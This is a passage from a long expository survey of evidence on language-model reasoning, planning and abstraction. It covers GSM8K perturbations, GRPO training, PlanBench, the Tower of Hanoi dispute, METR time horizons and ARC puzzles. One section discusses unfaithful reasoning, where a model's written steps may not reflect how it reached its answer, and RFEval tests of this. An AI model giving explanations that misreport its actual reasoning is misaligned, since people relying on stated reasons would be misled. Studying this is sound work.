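The effect comes from how these models are trained. Training on a sentence that puts A before B adjusts the weights to make B more probable after A, but not to make A more probable after B. To supply the missing direction, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and got far better results on reversed questions. Other researchers hide words in a sentence and train the model to fill them in. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined models trained that way and found signs that they answered questions in both directions by storing each direction as a separate entry, without a single representation of the fact.

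The reversal curse is weaker evidence about reasoning than its name suggests. Berglund and colleagues report that GPT-4 draws the reverse conclusion "perfectly well" when the original statement is in its context window. The failure concerns what a model learns from a fact during training, and it doesn't show how well the model can reason from premises in its context window.

Newer models still show the effect, but it looks more like a problem of recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models, and all but one recalled facts less often when the question reversed their usual order. GPT-5 scored 82.9% in the usual direction and 74% in reverse. Reversed questions were no harder when the models only had to verify an answer, so the models had stored the connection but had trouble retrieving it. Letting them reason before answering narrowed the gap.

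### School problems with altered details

GSM8K is a popular benchmark of school mathematics problems that need only the four basic operations. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of its questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also made harder versions by adding conditions, such as a discount on phone bills above $10. In a final set, they added a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer.

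In one of these problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

The study covered 25 models. These three show the range, from a small open model to o1-preview, an early reasoning model:

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two added conditions | Irrelevant clause |
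|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79% | 42% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 95% | 88% | 63% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 93% | 94% | 77% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models can't reason logically and instead imitate steps from their training data. Their results with new names and numbers are weak evidence for this. GPT-4o's score hardly changed, and later work has challenged the smaller models' losses. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated this part of the study with 20 of the open models, using a statistical method that allows for some questions being harder than others. Only 8 models had a statistically significant change in accuracy. The new questions also contained larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder, and controlling for this explained half of the remaining cases. With only 100 original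 questions, the test could easily miss a small effect, so the reanalysis weakens the claim of a general decline but doesn't show that altered numbers make no difference.

The effect of the irrelevant clause is harder to explain away. Adding it lowered o1-preview's score by almost 19 percentage points compared with the original questions, and Długosz and colleagues did not retest it. Several models still failed when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause. School problems seldom include useless information, so a solver could reasonably assume that the five small kiwis matter. Pupils might have fallen for some of the questions too, but Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't test any. However, that assumption doesn't explain why, in another of their examples, o1-preview calculated last year's total when the question gave current prices, asked what a shopper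 should pay now and mentioned that prices were 10% lower last year.

Both studies tested models from 2024 or earlier. The irrelevant clause affected the strongest of those models least, but neither study shows whether it still affects models from 2026.

### How written steps and training on answers raised scores

A language model performs roughly the same amount of computation for each piece of text it produces. If it has to answer 47 × 36 immediately, all the work must fit into the computation behind the first few digits. If it first writes 47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 6 = 282, it uses more computation on the problem, and both results stay in the context window, where it can add them to get 1,692. Mirzadeh and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that writing out intermediate steps lets the usual type of network solve problems that it otherwise couldn't.

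Writing out reasoning can help a model even with questions that don't require steps, such as recalling a simple fact. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) tests two explanations for this on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first is that extra text gives the model time to compute, whatever the words are. The researchers tested this by replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler. The second is that writing down related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve, much as thinking about a school trip may bring back a classmate's name.

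In 2023, people usually got a model to write out its reasoning steps by asking for them, with mixed results. Wu and colleagues found that telling GPT-4 to think step by step raised its score in base-9 arithmetic from 23% to 39% but lowered its score in base 8 from 82% to 60%. GPT-4 could write steps but had not been trained to write steps that lead to correct answers.

Reinforcement learning supplied this training. A common version, called GRPO, works like this:

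1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem. They differ because it picks each next piece of text partly at random.
2. A program checks each final answer against the known one, or runs the model's code on a set of tests.
3. The procedure compares each solution's score with the group's average. If two solutions out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct one is 0.75 above it and each wrong one 0.25 below.
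4. Training makes the text of the above-average solutions more probable and the text of the others less probable, and then moves on to another problem.

This procedure requires problems with answers that a program can check, but not worked solutions. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, their scores are equal and the model learns nothing from them, so the problems must be ones it can solve at least some of the time. The procedure also rewards a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty steps as much as a sound one.

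In *From Reasoning to Code*, Pennino et al. (2025) used GRPO to train a model with seven billion weights to solve GSM8K problems by writing programs in Lisp. The share it solved within four attempts rose from 57% to 87%. But on the altered problems with two added conditions, the standard procedure reduced accuracy from 59% to 20% when the prompt included one worked example. The researchers then changed the reward to take account of the solution's length and removed a penalty for differing from the original model. With these changes, training raised accuracy on the same kind of problem, this time with no worked example, from 30% to 67%. Mirzadeh and colleagues had doubted that more training would improve reasoning on these problems. The second result suggests that it can, at least in one small model, but that the details of the training matter a great deal.

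The length of the reasoning matters too. On a set of 108 puzzles from *A2RBench*, GPT-5 solved 41 using about 3,200 pieces of text per puzzle, while the later GPT-5.4 solved 25 using about 1,000. A newer model can do worse than an older one if it writes less, so anyone comparing models needs to report how much reasoning each one did.

### Mathematics in 2026

Training on checkable answers had its most visible success in mathematics. The hardest level of FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI, is Tier 4, which consists of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and that Epoch declared the level saturated.

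The two figures come from different versions of the test. Epoch published a corrected set in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The corrections alone can't account for the rise, because even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, the best model of 2025 would have solved fewer than one in ten of the rest.

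In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. If the results hold up, they are better evidence of novel reasoning than any benchmark score, because benchmark problems have known answers, while most research problems don't, so the model can't have found these results in its training data. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) that many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, and at publication some of them had yet to be checked by a person. A Lean proof is strong evidence that a conclusion follows from its formal premises, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and that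 the result is new and interesting.

### Reasoning without an answer key

Much everyday reasoning has no answer that a program can look up. A doctor deciding between two diagnoses, or a committee judging whether a rule is fair, reaches a conclusion that new information may overturn. Philosophers call such reasoning defeasible. Developers can't easily apply the training procedure above to it, and testers can't easily score it.

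*ArgGYM* (2026) tests part of this kind of reasoning with a program that generates networks of arguments and verifies the answers. Recent models' results are uneven. Gemini 3.8 Flash, run with little reasoning, scored above 90% on both reported measures for a formalisation task but below 25% on both for a task involving chains. More reasoning might have helped. Because a program can verify the answers, the benchmark provides little evidence about judgements on which informed people disagree.

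A test of syllogisms compares a model's answers with its reasoning more directly. A classic syllogism has two premises and a conclusion about categories, such as "all Greeks are human, all humans are mortal, so all Greeks are mortal". *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026) tested GPT-5 on all 256 forms in four different wordings. The model had to decide whether the statements could be true together and, if so, draw a diagram of overlapping circles to show how. It got 93.4% of the decisions right with ordinary words and all of them right with long strings of random symbols. Familiar content therefore hindered GPT-5 here, whereas Wu and colleagues had found that it helped GPT-4. But in about 10% of those correct decisions, GPT-5's explanation was wrong.

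GPT-5 got every yes-or-no decision right but gave wrong explanations. The test can't show whether the model reached its decisions by a different route from the one it presented, or reasoned correctly and then drew badly.

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. It may not always do so. The reinforcement learning described above rewards the final answer, so the steps don't have to be an accurate record. One explanation in *Thinking to Recall* is that meaningless filler can improve a model's recall. If that is right, some of the useful computation doesn't appear in the written steps. But the steps are sometimes clearly connected to the answer. In the kiwi problem, o1-mini wrote that it was subtracting five and gave a total that was five too low.

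One way to test faithfulness is to interfere with the reasoning steps. *RFEval* (2026) inserts reasoning that supports a particular answer, then has a grader identify which answer each later part of the output supports. If the model's later reasoning supports one answer and its final response gives another, the reasoning can't fully explain the response. If the model openly rejects the inserted reasoning and its answer changes accordingly, that is some evidence that the steps influence the answer.

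An unfaithful explanation doesn't make a correct proof wrong, and others can check the proof themselves. It matters more in a medical or legal judgement, where a person may have only the stated reasons to rely on.

### What GPT-4 met and what current models meet

GPT-4 could reason only under a lenient definition of the word. It could follow a chain of deduction in a short problem and sometimes apply a rule it had rarely encountered. But it often failed to apply a rule it had just shown it understood, and it did much better on common tasks than on rare ones.

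The leading models of 2026 meet a much higher standard on mathematics problems with definite answers. They perform at the level of specialists, including on problems written to be new. Memorised solutions can't plausibly explain their success on new problems, so "language models only recite" is no longer tenable as a general claim. The models also write the intermediate steps themselves, so they have no outside help in the ordinary sense.

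Their reliability elsewhere is less certain. GPT-5, released in 2025, still made mistakes on syllogisms written in plain words, and reasoning models from that year often failed to infer the hidden cause of a result. A person who could solve research problems in mathematics would rarely have trouble with either task, which supports Melanie Mitchell's warning against interpreting a machine's exam results as we would a person's.

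## Planning and problem solving

Planning means choosing a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Inferring from an announcement that the last train has gone is reasoning, while working out how to get home by two buses and a lift from a friend is planning. Someone who bakes a familiar cake from memory also reaches a goal, but doesn't have to plan because they already know the steps. Carrying out a plan is a separate skill, since a driver can choose a good route and still miss a turning.

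Language models have seen so many recipes and itineraries in training that recall can easily be mistaken for planning. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) distinguish knowing which actions are possible from ordering them so that each can be carried out in turn and none undoes another. They argue that a wedding plan mostly requires knowledge, which models have plenty of, and that people who read such plans tend to give them the benefit of the doubt. In their tests, they gave the model a complete list of actions, so that it only had to order them, and checked the result with a program.

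### A problem with four blocks

Blocksworld is a standard test of this kind of planning. The solver rearranges blocks on a table, moving one block at a time. In one problem from *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for language models, a red block stands on a blue one, and a yellow block stands on an orange one. The goal is to put the orange block on the red one.

A state is the list of facts that are true at one moment, such as "yellow is on orange", "red is clear" (nothing is on top of it) and "the hand is empty". Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The shortest plan has four actions:

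| Action | Preconditions | Main effects |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack yellow from orange | Yellow is on orange, yellow is clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds yellow, orange is clear |
| Put down yellow | The hand holds yellow | Yellow is on the table, the hand is empty |
| Pick up orange | Orange is on the table, orange is clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds orange |
| Stack orange on red | The hand holds orange, red is clear | Orange is on red, the hand is empty |

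A program can check any plan by going through its actions in order, starting from the initial state. For each action, it confirms that the preconditions hold and then updates the facts. The plan is valid if every precondition holds and the facts after the last action include the goal. A plan that began by picking up the orange block would fail immediately, because the yellow block is on top of it.

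GPT-4's plan for this problem was valid because it reached the goal, but it wasn't optimal. The plan also moved the red block to the table, which added two unnecessary actions.

Every solvable Blocksworld problem can be solved by putting all the blocks on the table and building the required towers from the bottom up, so finding a valid plan takes little search. Finding the shortest plan can take a great deal. Four blocks can stand in 73 different arrangements and ten blocks in nearly 59 million, so a solver that tried them all would soon run out of time.

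### GPT-4's failures

Arithmetic puzzles in the Sparks paper exposed GPT-4's weak planning. In one, the Microsoft team asked the model to change exactly one number on the left side of 9 × 4 + 6 × 6 = 72 so that the total became 99. Changing the 4 to a 7 works. GPT-4 correctly worked out that it needed 27 more and that 27 is 9 × 3, but it then changed the 9 to a 12, which gives only 84. It also failed to write a poem whose last line reversed the word order of the first and still made sense. The team argued that GPT-4 does badly when an early choice has to suit a later one because it writes one piece of text after another and can't go back.

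PlanBench supplied the scoring rule and the human comparison that those demonstrations lacked. When Valmeekam and colleagues described the rules of Blocksworld in plain English, GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 problems (35%), though each had only three to five blocks. Including a worked example in the prompt, or asking the model to track the state after each action, made almost no difference. The researchers also gave 50 people one problem each. Of these, 39 found a valid plan and 35 found an optimal one.

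They then disguised the problems by changing the names. In one version "pick up" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast" and "on the table" became "planet". Another version used random strings of letters and digits. The preconditions and effects stayed the same, so a conventional planning program solves the disguised problems just as it solves the originals. A model that works from the stated rules should also solve them, while one that relies on what it has read about blocks and tables should do much worse. GPT-4 solved one of the 600 problems with misleading words and none with random strings.

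The disguise could have hurt GPT-4 merely by confusing it, as it might confuse a person, though the researchers didn't test the disguised problems on people. A later experiment makes this explanation less likely. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the problems when the prompt included a key for translating the strange words back into the ordinary ones. GPT-4 could have translated each problem and then planned as usual, which would have given it a score of around 35%.

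GPT-4 also made more basic mistakes than forgetting that a block was covered. The researchers re-marked its plans with a checker that ignored all preconditions and never made a fact false, so every action was always possible and nothing could undo earlier progress. About 39% of the plans still didn't reach the goal.

GPT-4 could often repair a faulty plan in a familiar setting if something else found the errors. In one test, it retried 50 Blocksworld problems it had failed, up to 15 times each, with a checking program pointing out its errors. It solved 41 of them, but only 5 of 50 when the problems had misleading names.

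GPT-4 sometimes planned successfully, mostly when the problem used familiar words. If planning ability is judged by a standard close to human performance, these results contradict the claim that models like GPT-4 lacked only the ability to learn from experience.

### Longer plans and impossible goals

OpenAI's first reasoning model changed the picture in September 2024. Valmeekam and colleagues tested o1-preview, an early version, on the same 600 problems. These are the scores without a worked example:

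| Names in the problem | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35% | 98% |
| Misleading words | 0.2% | 53% |
| Random strings | 0% | 37% |

The researchers had regarded earlier language models as approximate retrieval systems, but they described o1 as an approximate reasoner. However, o1 did poorly on larger problems. It scored 24% on 110 problems with 6 to 20 blocks, whose shortest plans had 20 to 40 actions, even though the problems used ordinary names.

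o1-preview also did badly when no plan could work. The team altered 100 of the small problems to make their goals impossible. The model correctly identified 27 as impossible, produced full plans for 54, all necessarily wrong, and gave an empty answer for the other 19. A planner that can't recognize impossible goals is a liability in ordinary life, where many goals can't be achieved.

Puzzles about moving blocks differ from many tasks that people call planning. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) classifies fitting meetings or city visits into a calendar as scheduling, which means allocating limited time and resources. A scheduler doesn't have to track how each action changes what is possible next, and the general problem is mathematically easier. By that classification, one of the two planning benchmarks in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, the trip through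 several cities, is a scheduling test.

Models have since caught up with specialised software. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, created 360 new problems in eight settings, including Blocksworld, elevator control and planetary rovers. The largest Blocksworld problem had 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and the conventional planners had 30 minutes each on a single processor core. The table gives the number of problems solved:

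| Solver | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA, a widely used planner | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a 2023 competition winner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems when they were disguised in the way that GPT-4 had failed on. The disguise may not have been complete, because Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight settings from their structure alone, for instance by identifying a grid with pushable boxes as the computer game Sokoban. But recognition does not seem to explain its success, since it solved seven fewer problems in those four settings and also seven fewer in the four it never recognised.

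Gemini 3.1 Pro's results varied widely between settings. It solved all 45 problems about collecting spanners and 44 of 45 about making sandwiches for children with allergies, where Corrêa and colleagues note that the actions follow repetitive patterns. It solved 16 of the 45 rover problems, about half as many as the conventional planners. In Blocksworld it often used the simple method of putting every block on the table first. Following that method for hundreds of actions without error requires keeping accurate track of the blocks but not much search.

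*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, by Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), examines the length of models' plans and claims that models track the theoretical optimum "with near-perfect precision". Its detailed results are more modest. In a set of Blocksworld problems that required up to 220 blocks from different towers, Gemini 3 Pro found valid plans for about 58% and optimal ones for 21%. The optimal method was simple because no tower held more than one required block, so the model could dig each one out separately. When each tower held two, Gemini found valid plans just as often but optimal ones for only 10% of problems, and its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary.

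The same paper offers indirect evidence about how the model worked. When Gemini succeeded, it wrote about 47 pieces of reasoning text for each step of the optimal plan, however large the problem was, as one would expect if it traced the towers and simulated the moves in order. The evidence is indirect because Google shows users only a summary of the model's reasoning.

These scores count only valid plans, so they do not show whether newer models can recognise an impossible goal, which may require a separate ability. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 openly available models on 1,040 questions about planning problems. Some questions were about what a single action would do, or whether it was possible yet. Others were about whether any sequence of actions could reach a given state, or which facts every successful plan must make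 true at some point, such as "orange is clear" in the four-block problem.

The researchers compared several statistical models of the answers. The one that best balanced accuracy with simplicity gave each language model two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and each question two difficulties, b₁ and b₂:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, being good at one ability can't make up for being bad at the other. A model with a 90% chance on one part and a 20% chance on the other answers correctly 18% of the time. A version that let the two abilities make up for each other, as an arithmetic mean does, fitted the answers less well.

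Larger models, and models that wrote out their reasoning, were better at following individual actions but hardly better at judging what was reachable at all. The largest models in the study had 27 billion weights, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models, so it is an open question whether the strongest models show the same pattern. If they do, planning is two abilities, and more reasoning text mostly improves the ability to follow actions.

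### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models break down completely once puzzles become complex enough. They used four puzzles whose size they could increase one step at a time. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopping place, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 disks take 7 moves, 8 take 255 and 15 take 32,767. The other puzzles were Blocksworld, swapping rows of checkers, and River Crossing, in which the player ferries pairs of people across a river in a small boat while obeying rules about who may be left together.

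"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with versions that didn't write out their reasoning. On small puzzles, the versions without written reasoning did as well or better and used less text. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. As the puzzles neared the size at which the reasoning models failed completely, those models also wrote less, although they were well below their 64,000-token limit. The paper concluded that these models hadn't developed a general ability to solve planning problems.

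The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), blamed the design of the tests. Alex Lawsen wrote it with Anthropic's Claude Opus. Its most damaging objection is that some of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three people, and Apple's scoring counted every attempt at these puzzles as a failure. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the general condition: a boat for *k* people is enough if *k* is at least 4 or there are at most 2*k* − 1 pairs.

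Lawsen also objected that the models had reached the limit on how much they could write. A move takes about ten pieces of text, so a 15-disk solution would need more than 300,000, about five times the 64,000 allowed. But that allowance is enough for 12 disks, and most of the models collapsed before 9, where the full list of moves takes only about 5,000 pieces. Lawsen's earlier draft had put the limit at six or seven disks, which would have explained the collapse, but it wrongly assumed that the models wrote out all the previous moves at every step. The corrected version suggested that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write, and quoted one that broke off "to avoid making this too long".

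Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and nearly all the programs were correct. He acknowledged that the number of trials was small. The experiment also provides little evidence about planning, because the standard program for the Tower of Hanoi appears in many textbooks and a model could reproduce it from memory. Apple's version has a related weakness. Once a player knows the method, each move follows from the last, so a long solution mainly tests whether the player can carry out the procedure without a mistake.

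The impossible River Crossing puzzles and the largest Hanoi puzzles are therefore worthless as evidence. The remaining results show that several reasoning models from early 2025 failed on solvable puzzles whose solutions fitted easily within the allowance, and that they tended to reduce their effort as the puzzles became harder. Without a human comparison group, nobody knows how many people would have written out 511 moves correctly. The stronger claim, that reasoning models face a fundamental barrier at this level of complexity, now looks weak, because GPT-5 found a valid plan with 1,729 steps for an elevator problem in tests by Corrêa and colleagues.

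### Planning ahead inside the network

All of this evidence concerns plans that models write down. Researchers at Anthropic found that a model can also plan without writing the plan down, even though it produces text one piece at a time. GPT-4's failure with the reversible poem fits the view that models can't do this. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku while it wrote rhyming couplets, searching for patterns of activity that correspond to particular concepts.

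In one case the first line described a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". The patterns for "rabbit" and "habit", another possible rhyme, were already active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted the pattern for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

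The interventions matter because the activity alone could have been a side effect. Changing the intended last word changed the words before it, so the model was using that word as a target. This meets the definition of planning in a small way, since the model chose an end and then selected steps towards it. But the plan covered only one line of verse, and no word made a later one impossible, as a badly placed block can. The team also said its method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, so the finding shows that such planning occurs in one model but not how common it is.

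### Solving problems over hours

Problem solving needs more than a good plan. Burnell and colleagues define it as finding effective solutions to problems in a particular domain. In Blocksworld, the solver knows every relevant fact in advance and every action works. Someone repairing unfamiliar software has to find out what is wrong, try a repair, and revise the plan when the repair breaks something else. This can take a whole day, and early mistakes that go unnoticed can ruin the later work.

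METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures this with a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. The length is the time a skilled person needs, however long the model takes. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, and it works as follows:

1. People with relevant skills do a range of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Their times give each task its length.
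2. The model attempts the same tasks several times inside a harness that lets it run programs and see the results.
3. The researchers fit a curve to the results that relates the chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%.

With *t* for the length of a task and *h* for the 50% horizon, one can write the curve as:

P(success) = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*]

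The number *k* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is 1/2 whatever *k* is.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4's 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's at 60 minutes and GPT-5's at 214 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May 2026, gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours. That is more than 270 times GPT-4's figure, or about eight doublings in three years. METR's corrections in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, which is small compared with this increase.

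A 50% success rate is much too low for most work that people would hand over without checking. Kwa and colleagues estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 59 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80%. These figures imply a *k* of almost exactly 1. If the curve held that far, the model would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about 36 seconds. The gap can be wider in stronger models. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, and the 80% figure was no better than that of some earlier models. The length of task a model can sometimes complete may therefore grow much faster than the length it can complete reliably.

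The people METR timed were usually new to the code they worked on, and the maintainers of a piece of software can often fix it several times faster. A horizon of 16 hours is therefore closer to two days' work by a capable newcomer than by an experienced employee. The tasks also have clear goals and mostly automatic scoring, unlike projects in which much of the work is finding out what the client wants.

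METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. Few of the tasks take a person that long, and a model that solves nearly all of them fails too rarely for METR to tell where the model's success rate drops to 50%. Estimates were already imprecise at shorter lengths. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under 2 hours to more than 20. Narrowing the interval requires longer tasks, and METR has to pay skilled people to spend days on each one to measure how long it takes.

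## Abstraction

Abstraction means finding a feature that several cases share and applying it to a new case. For example, a hotel guest opens her room and the gym with the same card, then tries it on the car park barrier. She has picked out what the card does and ignored the kind of entrance.

The tests of reasoning and planning described so far mostly supplied the rule and checked whether the model could follow it. Wu and colleagues told GPT-4 to add in base 9, and PlanBench listed the preconditions and effects of every action. A test of abstraction supplies only examples, so the solver has to find the rule before applying it. This form of inductive reasoning is difficult because any few examples share many features, most of which won't matter in the next case.

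### Intelligence as efficient learning

The best-known tests of abstraction for machines began with François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet argued that a machine's skill at a task reveals little about its intelligence. A person who plays chess well must have learned it using a general ability that could also be used to learn other things. A chess program may have no such ability, because its developers can give it skill by building in their own knowledge or adding training data.

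Chollet's extreme case is a program that stores every situation from its training with the right response, and handles a new situation by copying the response from the most similar stored one. With unlimited training data, it could master any video game, but it would fail in situations unlike those it had stored.

He therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. Suppose two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks they couldn't have prepared for. The more intelligent one is the one that ends up more skilled. His formula, in slightly simpler notation, is:

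I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ *p* × GD / (P + E)]

- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value of reaching it.
- The sum Σ covers every course of training that would bring the system to that level, and *p* is the probability of each.
- P (priors) is the share of the solution that the system already contains when it starts.
- E (experience) is the relevant new information it receives while learning, measured on the same scale.
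- GD (generalisation difficulty) is the share of the solution that the system still has to work out, given what it started with and the simplest program that handles the training examples.

Suppose two systems learn to solve a task, with ω, θ and *p* all equal to 1. The first starts with a tenth of the solution and receives information worth another two tenths. Its generalisation difficulty is 0.6, so it scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The second starts with eight tenths of the solution and receives another tenth. Little remains for it to work out, so its generalisation difficulty is only 0.1, and it scores 0.1 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.11. The first system's intelligence score is 18 times the second's, even though the two are equally skilled.

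Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because Chollet measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, and no general method can find that length. The formula is still a useful guide to what a test should control. Anything relevant that a language model learned in training counts as prior knowledge when the test begins. Success on a puzzle about coloured squares is much less impressive if the model trained on thousands of similar puzzles, but knowing French history does not make it less impressive.

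Chollet didn't claim that his definition of intelligence was the only correct one. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. The definition fits poorly with a list of abilities. It gives no credit for knowledge itself, so an experienced doctor who learns slowly could rank below a quick student. It also combines two of Gottfredson's items, since a system can learn a rule from few examples only if it picks out the right feature in them.

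### A puzzle that two rules fit

Chollet created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), later renamed ARC-AGI-1, to put the definition into practice. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids of coloured squares. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must then apply the rule to a new grid and get every square right.

The puzzles are meant to require only knowledge that people have from birth or very early childhood. Chollet listed four kinds: objects hold together and persist, some objects pursue goals, small quantities can be counted and compared, and shapes have positions, distances, insides and outsides. This restriction keeps prior knowledge roughly constant across test-takers, and showing only a few examples limits their experience with each puzzle.

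The following puzzle is modelled on a real one. Each input is a single row of squares and each output is one square. Testers usually give a language model the grid as digits, one for each colour, so the table shows both:

| | Input colours | Input digits | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | Red, green, yellow | 2 3 4 | Green (3) |
| Example 2 | Blue, blue, yellow, blue, blue | 1 1 4 1 1 | Yellow (4) |
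| Example 3 | Light blue, grey, green | 8 5 3 | Grey (5) |
| Test | Red, blue, green | 2 1 3 | ? |

Most people would notice that the output is always the middle square and answer blue. Another rule fits all three examples: the output is the second smallest of the digits that occur least often, or the only such digit if there is just one. For the test row, that rule gives 2, which is red.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 stated the second rule for the real puzzle, as Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) report in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. Both rules led to the same square in that puzzle, so Claude's answer was correct. The digits were meant only as labels for the colours, and the intended rule did not involve their numerical order.

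### Grids and letter strings in the time of GPT-4

Many ARC puzzles combine several ideas, so a wrong answer doesn't show which idea the solver lacked. Moskvichev and colleagues (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, also worried that ARC might be too hard to be useful. They wrote easier puzzles around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", with ten puzzles per concept and three test grids per puzzle. A solver who understands "inside" should be able to use it whether the puzzle involves recolouring what is in a box or deleting it.

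Melanie Mitchell and colleagues tested GPT-4 on these puzzles in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) and found that it did much worse than people. The version that could see images did substantially worse than the version that read the grids as text.

Research from the same period on analogies was more contested. In a letter-string analogy, the solver might be given that abc changes to abd and have to work out what ijk changes to. The usual answer is ijl, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. In 2023 Taylor Webb and colleagues found that GPT-3 solved such problems as accurately as people.

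Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tested letter-string analogies with a reordered alphabet. Suppose the alphabet begins q, d, t, m, b, and qdt changes to qdm. Then dtm should change to dtb, because the last letter is replaced by the next one in the alphabet. According to Beger and colleagues' summary of this study and a similar one, changes that didn't affect people's performance made GPT-3 and GPT-4 less accurate.

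Webb and colleagues replied that the new problems also required counting along an unfamiliar sequence, a separate skill, and that GPT-4 could solve them when it was able to write and run code. If they are right, GPT-4 had found the abstract relation but needed help to apply it. But a person can find the next letter in a printed list without a computer, so their explanation still implies that GPT-4 was weak at applying the relation.

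### Three versions of ARC-AGI

Language models performed poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for five years. In 2024 a competition offered $600,000 for a program that solved 85% of a hidden set of puzzles, and the best entry solved 55.5%, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). After the competition, Chollet and colleagues tested an early version of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. It solved 76% of a different hidden set with little reasoning and 88% with a lot. Beger and colleagues note that people averaged 64% on a somewhat easier public set.

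The organisers, now called the ARC Prize Foundation, have since released two more versions:

| Version | Format | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
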